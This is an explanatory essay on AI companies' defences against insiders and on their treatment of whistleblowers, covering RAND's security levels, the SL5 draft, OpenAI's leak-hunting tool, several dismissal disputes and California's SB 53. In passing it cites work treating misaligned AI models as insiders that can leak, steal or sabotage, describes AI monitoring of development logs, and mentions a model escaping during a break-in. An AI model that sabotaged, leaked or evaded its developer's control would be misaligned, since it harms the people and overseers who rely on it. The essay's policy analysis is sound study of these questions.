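The usual standard for judging AI companies' security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats. The study defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

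| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited permissions, access logs, backups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider-threat programme |
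| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage for weights, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

SL3 is the first security level meant to protect against insiders. RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only SL2. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

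The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to keep the number low, because if 20 people each have the same 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is only about 2%. But many researchers need to work with the models, including those who study whether they are safe. RAND suggests reducing this conflict between security and research with software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely.

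RAND's levels measure protection against theft, and the study explicitly excludes damage to a model. Many of the same measures help against both, but a company could protect its weights from thieves and still be worse at protecting a training run from its own staff. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a matching set of three levels for protecting models against tampering, which NIST, the US standards agency, would develop as voluntary standards. The proposal dates from June 2026, two years after RAND's study, so standards against sabotage seem well behind those against theft.

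### Work towards the highest level

In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, began work on the problem in March 2025 with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre firms. A year later it published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

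Thiergart and colleagues plan for a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A disgruntled engineer has far fewer resources, but a state might recruit one, so their draft also restricts staff. It divides them into five tiers, with deeper vetting, closer monitoring and stricter obligations for people with more sensitive access. Some of these obligations continue after they leave. Two people must authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and even staff in the top tier must work under a two-person rule in the most protected areas. Unlike RAND's study, the draft aims to keep models intact and available as well as secret, so it covers sabotage.

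Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5, or whether governments would have to help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national programme that would include work on personnel security. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies.

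Anthropic's view of what security is feasible has changed quickly. Its *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The company used the prototype mostly to test how much the restrictions would slow people down, and put less effort into physical security.

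### Where companies stood in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some measures from SL4. It also lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. In one, an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was giving only to selected organisations. In another, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. Both incidents suggest that a company's controls can be weaker in practice than they look on paper, though neither was sabotage by an employee.

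The SL3 estimate also does not show differences between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to securing model weights against insiders, while others had made no public commitments about security.

A company at roughly SL3 may still be unable to stop its own engineers. RAND put criminal syndicates and insiders on the same level because defending against each costs a similar amount, but the measures only partly overlap. A company could be good at keeping out criminals and much weaker against people who already have access.

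### Does Anthropic's standard cover its own authorised staff?

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including its own employees. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed this promise by changing a footnote. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded every "sophisticated insider", a term the policy applied to anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees who had no such access and could not request it.

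Critics thought such a late change suggested Anthropic could not meet the original wording. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, went further in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that the weights are only as secure as the data centres that hold them, which belong to other companies. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, but he doubted Anthropic could stop a determined team at one of those companies.

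Much of the argument was about who counted as an insider. Habryka thought the word naturally meant Anthropic's own staff, but that the definition could also include people at Amazon or Google with access to the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't say why the policy used different words. He believed the company was meeting its standard. Another participant argued that good cloud providers design their systems so that even their own staff can't read a customer's data.

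The wording about data centres was unclear, but Anthropic's own authorised staff plainly fell outside the amended standard, so the company no longer promised that its defences would be strong enough to stop them. Anthropic had still planned approvals and monitoring for these staff, and the employee who replied to Habryka said that a theft by someone outside the standard could still be a security incident.

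Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections and sets a more ambitious goal for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, even malicious employees with the highest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and that controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It does plan to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI models.

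### Why insiders are still hard to stop

Insiders remain very difficult to defend against. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most serious risks for the theft of weights and trade secrets, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that employees or contractors with privileged access could misuse, steal or sabotage models that a company keeps internal.

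Staff are hard to guard against because they need access to do their jobs. They start with valid credentials and know how the systems work, while an outsider has to break in first. Vetting helps, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that ordinary background checks may miss capable people working for a foreign state. A check at hiring would be even less likely to identify an engineer who joined in good faith and came to fear the work years later, because there would have been nothing to find yet.

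A company can make serious harm harder for one employee to cause, easier to trace through logs and quicker to repair, but it can't rule it out. An employee considering sabotage can therefore expect less benefit from it and a higher chance of being caught.

### OpenAI's search for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to find out who has given information to journalists. The news site The Information reported this, citing one person familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* summarises the report. After an article about the company's internal affairs is published, OpenAI's security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or conversations that contain the published information, checks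 who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

Nobody outside the company knows how well this tool works. The Decoder says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with it, and what makes the version special is also unknown. OpenAI's engineers have described an internal AI agent that can search company documents and messages, which might be the basis for the tool. OpenAI has dismissed people it accused of leaking, but no public evidence links those dismissals to the tool.

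Having access to a document is weak evidence of leaking it. If 200 people could read a memo and one of them gave it to a reporter, a list of everyone with access contains 199 innocent people. Even if other clues narrow the list to ten, at least nine are innocent. The tool could still discourage employees from talking to the press, even if it never identifies a source, because those who have read about it don't know how well it works either.

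### Automation and an employee's leverage

In the earlier example of the replacement effect, a company took three months to replace a researcher. AI may soon reduce that delay to almost nothing. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the start of 2027. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The think tank IFP examined the July open letter's claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and found evidence of rapid progress in that direction.

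One of Anthropic's tests for this stage is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A company whose models passed this test could almost immediately replace someone who resigned or refused a task, if it was willing to pay. Withholding effort would also achieve less. If 1,000 researchers share the work equally and one stops, output falls by 0.1%, or by 0.01% if AI does nine-tenths of the work. AI could also review every change to the code and read every log, which human colleagues don't have time to do.

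But automation could give more power to the people who remain. A company that needs only 50 researchers may let each one direct thousands of AI agents and use systems that it once divided among many teams. These researchers would also make the decisions that the company hadn't handed over to AI, so losing one of them might matter more than losing their share of the work.

In 2008, Terry Childs, the main engineer of San Francisco's computer network, refused to give up administrative control of it. The network kept running, but for 12 days officials couldn't manage important parts of it because only he had the passwords. A highly automated AI company could become just as dependent on a few people unless it kept requiring a second person's approval for important actions.

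A smaller staff would also have fewer people who might wrongly decide to commit sabotage. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of 50 people makes this mistake is about 5%. Automation could therefore make sabotage rarer but more damaging when it happened.

AI companies also need to watch their models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with authorised access to sensitive systems can leak, steal or sabotage as a person can. They were writing about government agencies, but AI companies give their models similar access. Anthropic hopes that by January 2027 AI will check records of all its critical development work for suspicious behaviour by both humans and models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Employees will therefore probably face closer monitoring even if none of them commits sabotage.

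### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Pistillo and colleagues explain that the usual definition of insider risk covers anyone who uses authorised access in a way that causes harm, even with good intentions. They classify whistleblowing by an AI model as a possible leak if it reveals sensitive government information. This makes sense for an agency that guards military secrets, but the public may need to know about a danger that an AI company forbids its employees to disclose.

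A company can record everyone who opens or copies a model's weights with little effect on whistleblowers, because nobody needs the weights to describe a danger. Searching staff messages for the source of a news story threatens them much more directly. Such a search is meant to find sources like the employees who spoke to Mills.

Anthropic could use its central logs to identify an employee who had damaged a training run, but also one who had looked up an alarming test result shortly before someone reported it anonymously. The logs might also help a whistleblower, for instance by proving that a test took place when managers had denied that it did. But the company controls the logs and decides who may search them.

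Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its safety policy. They can report anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. The board receives a summary every quarter. In 2026, Anthropic also introduced a way to make informal enquiries about possible breaches. These protections are useful, but the reporting process is for breaches of the policy, and an employee might think the company is endangering everyone while following its policy perfectly. Companies could reduce the conflict between security and internal reporting by keeping the people who hunt for leaks away from the reporting system, and by requiring a board member's approval before anyone searches staff messages.

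If a company discovered sabotage by an employee, it would have good grounds to tighten its security. RAND found that experts disagreed most about strict measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A real case of sabotage would help those who already want such measures. Managers could monitor messages more widely, test employees' loyalty more often and let fewer people access the strongest models.

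Sabotage could make honest warnings rarer if the company responded by restricting access to information. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its policy notes that these readers can object if the public version leaves out too much. If sabotage led the company to cut that number to ten, fewer people could notice a danger, and anyone who told the public about it would be easier to identify.

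## How AI companies have treated whistleblowers and leakers

Employees can report a danger without sabotaging anything, but they may lose their job or a large sum of money. Most of the well-documented disputes involve OpenAI. In several, the company says it dismissed an employee for misconduct or mishandling information, while the employee says the dismissal was punishment for raising concerns.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

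Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In an internal memo, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the colleagues and leaders who saw the memo mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

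OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. They didn't know what either man was said to have leaked, and little has become public about Izmailov's case.

In June Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures AGI would require, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that this was normal at OpenAI at the time, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that a link to some internal slides didn't work for outsiders. By his account, when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this could hardly be a secret, since the company had publicly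 given the superalignment team a four-year goal in 2023.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't at first remember who had received the document, and it disliked his telling outsiders that AGI would become a government project. Before he was fired, a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling on that board to resign.

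The main dispute is whether the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he already had a warning over the memo. A company spokesperson said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The two statements can't both be right, and no outsider has seen the records that might settle the dispute. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI penalised him for informing the board, whose job is to supervise the company's leaders.

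The accounts of the security incident don't match either. The Star reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The article says Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo after this breach. But according to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he may have meant a different incident, or somebody has the order of events wrong.

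Former colleagues disagree about how discreet he was. Several researchers told Goldman (2025), for a Fortune profile, that he had casually told the head of another AI firm at a holiday party how many specialised chips OpenAI had, and two said they had overheard it. Both men deny this, and it played no part in his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner is also an imperfect example of someone punished for fearing extinction. His case is better evidence of how OpenAI treated an employee who went over his managers' heads. His memo was about espionage, and two months after leaving he published a long essay urging America to stay ahead of China. He also started a hedge fund to invest in the AI boom, and by October 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that some people who are very worried about extinction think he "sold out".

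### Vested equity and non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first equity was due to vest, or become his to keep. The company still offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an exit agreement. He refused, saying that "freedom is priceless". Other departing employees had a harder choice, because OpenAI threatened to take away equity that had already vested.

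OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. It had no end date, and people who signed it weren't allowed to reveal that it existed. OpenAI threatened to take back the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign within 60 days. This equity was pay they had already earned, unlike the extra severance that companies often offer in return for silence, which a departing employee can turn down and be no worse off.

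Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company was worth more to them than his equity, so he didn't sign the non-disparagement agreement. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that it made up 85% of his family's net worth. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000.

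Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days the company began writing to former employees to release them from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

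In its letters, OpenAI told some former employees that it was "releasing" them from the non-disparagement term, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that his letter let him criticise OpenAI but might still forbid him to mention that the agreement had existed. He asked for permission to talk about it, and OpenAI agreed.

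OpenAI also had less obvious ways to put pressure on equity holders. Because it was a private company, they could usually sell only when it arranged a sale. CNBC reported that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Company documents also let OpenAI buy back a former employee's equity at "fair market value". Staff had told the tax authorities that new grants were worth $0, so some feared the company could take their equity for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done this, and after the Vox report it promised not to use sales to punish critics.

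Removing the agreements didn't free former employees to say everything they knew. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed one. She thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person learned inside the company. She also said that a company can put informal pressure on critics, for example by no longer collaborating with them or by making life harder for their friends who still work there.

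Even so, Kokotajlo's refusal helped end a policy that had kept many former employees quiet, and he didn't have to deceive anyone or damage anything. That weakens the premise that no less harmful act would work as well as sabotage. The evidence is modest, though, because OpenAI gave up a contract term that it found embarrassing, which is much easier than giving up a training run.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

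In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements could stop employees from reporting wrongdoing to the government, as well as from criticising the company in public. According to the complaint, the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC rewards for useful tips.

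The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a confidentiality term, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report. They also sent the complaint to Senator Chuck Grassley, who said OpenAI's practices seemed to discourage whistleblowing.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. On 1 August Altman said the company had cancelled those terms for current and former employees, along with its power to cancel vested equity. There appears to be no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint. OpenAI had begun changing its contracts in May, before the complaint, so the earlier publicity probably mattered more, though the complaint may also have contributed.

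### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024, asked every leading AI company to let its staff speak more freely. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Nanda. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

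It listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and complained that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Laws on whistleblowing mostly cover illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were still legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing critics through their vested equity.
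2. A way for staff to report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter proposed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff would have to use it before going public and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they would remain free to take their concerns to the public. A company that feared leaks could therefore protect itself by creating a reporting system that employees trusted.

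It did not specify who would decide that the other processes had failed. An employee might think a board had failed if it considered a warning carefully and disagreed. The principles also left unclear whether employees who went public as a last resort could reveal trade secrets, which were explicitly protected only in the principle on open criticism. A serious warning might be impossible to explain without describing how a model works.

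Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought these gaps were dangerous. He supported some protection for whistleblowers but said the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they judged that they should. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later expose what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her view on planned launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

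Achiam's worry seems fair when applied to disclosures, but the letter asked for less freedom than he suggested, since staff would have to use any adequate internal process first. Askell's experience shows that people can tolerate a colleague who may object, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would tolerate one who may go to the press.

Platformer criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Confidentiality agreements may partly explain the lack of detail. But Nanda said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at his present or former employer, and that he was signing because companies trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust.

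### A dismissal after a dispute over "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, which Altman had announced the previous October. She reportedly doubted that the company could keep this content away from teenagers. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story. Beiermeister was a senior employee who had opposed a launch on safety grounds, though her objection was unrelated to extinction.

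OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. It denied that the dismissal was connected to issues she had raised, according to TechSpot. Beiermeister says the allegation is false.

The order of events fits both explanations. A company might use a discrimination complaint as a pretext to remove an opponent, but it also has to investigate such a complaint, whatever the accused person thinks of its products. Outsiders can't judge this complaint without details, and OpenAI has good reason to keep those private for the sake of the man who made it.

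Coincidence can also look like retaliation. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees dismisses 2% of them for misconduct each year, and one employee in ten has openly objected to some decision. Even if objecting has no effect on who is dismissed, about ten of the 100 people dismissed will be objectors. Each of the ten may suspect retaliation, and journalists are more likely to write about them than about the other 90.

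However, a company that wants to get rid of an objector can often find a rule that the person really did break, especially if many employees break it. The best test is whether the company treated others the same way for the same conduct. Aschenbrenner's claim that colleagues often sent safety ideas to outsiders would be strong evidence if records confirmed it, but the company holds those records. Without them, a dismissed employee usually has to rely on suspicious timing, or on managers who change their explanation or admit the real reason.

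### Three safety researchers in autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more people around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing", which means slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up and was the idea behind July's open letter. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

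Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Managers and board members knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
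| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied giving The Information material for an article about a new model design that would make AI harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them. They wrote that because the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was making up rules for working with outsiders as it went along.

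According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had all violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including keeping AI models easy to monitor and giving outside auditors access. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

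Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing, and Balesni has invited it to write to them directly if it has specific concerns. OpenAI may have a good reason not to publish the details. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of the company's infrastructure, and describing that could help an attacker. But security doesn't explain why the company couldn't privately tell three former employees what they had done wrong.

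The timing of the dismissals made outsiders suspicious. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with outside auditors, and the dismissals came two days after that. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI has policed its safety staff much more strictly than its own behaviour. The company had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and had kept at least one other incident quiet until outside investigators found it.

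This history gives OpenAI a motive to limit contact with outsiders, but doesn't show that it acted on it. The company had let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the break-in for six days, though it could have refused. An organisation that allows some sharing still has to forbid the rest. Charlie Bullock, a policy researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told his followers that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the employees had shared. He thought that no law protected disclosures to private safety groups, and that probably none should.

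The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever side is right. Wang wrote that they would teach employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with safety groups "could be next". If the three did break clear rules, OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining those rules. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Aschenbrenner's dispute in 2024 was also about what staff could send to outside researchers, so OpenAI had already had more than two years to clarify its rules.

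### Current policies for raising concerns

OpenAI was for a time the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic still had no public policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic has since published one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page version. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the new version adds definitions and country-specific rules.

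| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, on raising concerns generally | Yes, but only on breaches of its safety policy |
| Who receives reports | Managers, compliance staff or a hotline | The executive responsible for the safety policy, or an alternative recipient |
| Anonymous reporting | Yes, by hotline | Yes, through an outside firm's system |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden |

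Anthropic's published policy doesn't cover every kind of misconduct. According to AIWI's analysis, the company leaves other violations to policies that were not public when this one was published. The policy seems to let employees, board members and some outside research partners report suspected breaches. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other internal channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

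The difference in scope matters to someone who fears a danger that the safety policy allows, because a channel for reporting breaches doesn't cover that complaint. An Anthropic engineer could still raise it on the forum or with a manager. The Future of Life Institute treats credible safety concerns that involve no breach of a specific policy, including loss of control, as a separate subject that a whistleblowing policy can cover. Four companies said in its survey that they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, so their employees don't have to be certain that something is wrong before reporting it.

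Other companies are harder to compare. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and provide ways to report misconduct, but the codes mostly cover issues like fraud and harassment. AIWI has called on all AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It rates companies only on openness, so a high rating is not evidence that a company treats whistleblowers well.

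Outsiders would learn more if companies published how many reports they received, how many they upheld and what happened to the people who made them. Transformer reported that OpenAI had made no commitment to do this. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a hotline receives no calls because the company has few problems or because employees are afraid to use it. AIWI advises potential whistleblowers to consult an experienced lawyer and not rely only on a company's promises.

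### How far companies have met the Right to Warn demands

Companies have made their largest concessions on non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI backed down on its agreements, and in July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that any future non-disparagement term would not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the term existed.

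AI companies have partly met the demand for anonymous reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to offer a channel for them. The signatories wanted reports to also reach regulators and an independent expert organisation, and they wanted staff to be able to verify that the process was anonymous. The published systems mainly send reports to people inside the company, who may be able to guess who wrote a report if only a few employees knew about the problem.

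The demand for open criticism is harder to assess. In September 2026, while working for Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and OpenAI's chief scientist has criticised the race his own company is in. Companies tolerate some alarming opinions. But these were general warnings, which may embarrass an employer less than evidence that it broke a particular promise.

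No leading company is known to have accepted the demand to protect staff who publish confidential information after other processes fail. Even a company that wanted to hear about dangers might refuse, because it would be promising not to punish disclosures it hadn't seen. A company could more easily keep a narrower promise not to punish anyone for taking confidential evidence to a regulator or a named independent reviewer, while still forbidding staff to send it to the press. Employees could then report evidence of danger outside the company if its leaders ignored it.

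## What the law protects and what it punishes

An employee who can't rely on the company's promises may look to the law for protection. Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company may break no law by building a system that its own staff think could kill everyone.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain this gap in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. US government employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but private-sector workers have no equivalent federal protection. Federal law protects them only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter had complained about the same gap.

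Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body before the model escaped. They also point out that Congress passed its main whistleblower laws for finance only after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. With AI, legislators need to act before a disaster, because the disaster might be human extinction.

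### California's SB 53

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could mean a few members of a safety team or a large share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. The law generally excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

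A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

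- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Extinction caused by an AI that escaped human control would meet this definition, but an employee may find it harder to show that the danger is specific. Evidence that a particular model had evaded its monitoring would be much stronger than Hubinger's estimate of the danger from AI in general, which would probably not be enough. The law also doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk has to be, so an employee who puts the danger at 1% can't be sure of being protected. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which would make it hard to use against military work.

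Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside safety groups such as METR, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report serious AI incidents to that office. A covered employee who told the office about a danger that broke no law might therefore be unprotected.

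Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to any government agency. SB 53 helps them indirectly by giving AI companies more legal duties. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, and no developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company commits in its framework to a safety test before staff use a new model and managers skip the test, any employee can report the breach. But if the company fully follows a weak framework, employees who rely on the general law may have no suspected violation to report, and therefore no protection.

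An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This shift in the burden of proof would matter in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company held most of the records. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

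The state can fine a company no more than $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to LawAI. The smallest company that counts as large has 50,000 times that much revenue. Other breaches of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each. An employee's lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine for retaliation.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Directors receive the reports at least quarterly, unless they are accused in them. Employees need only good faith to use this channel, but LawAI notes that they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore be unprotected if the company discovered who they were.

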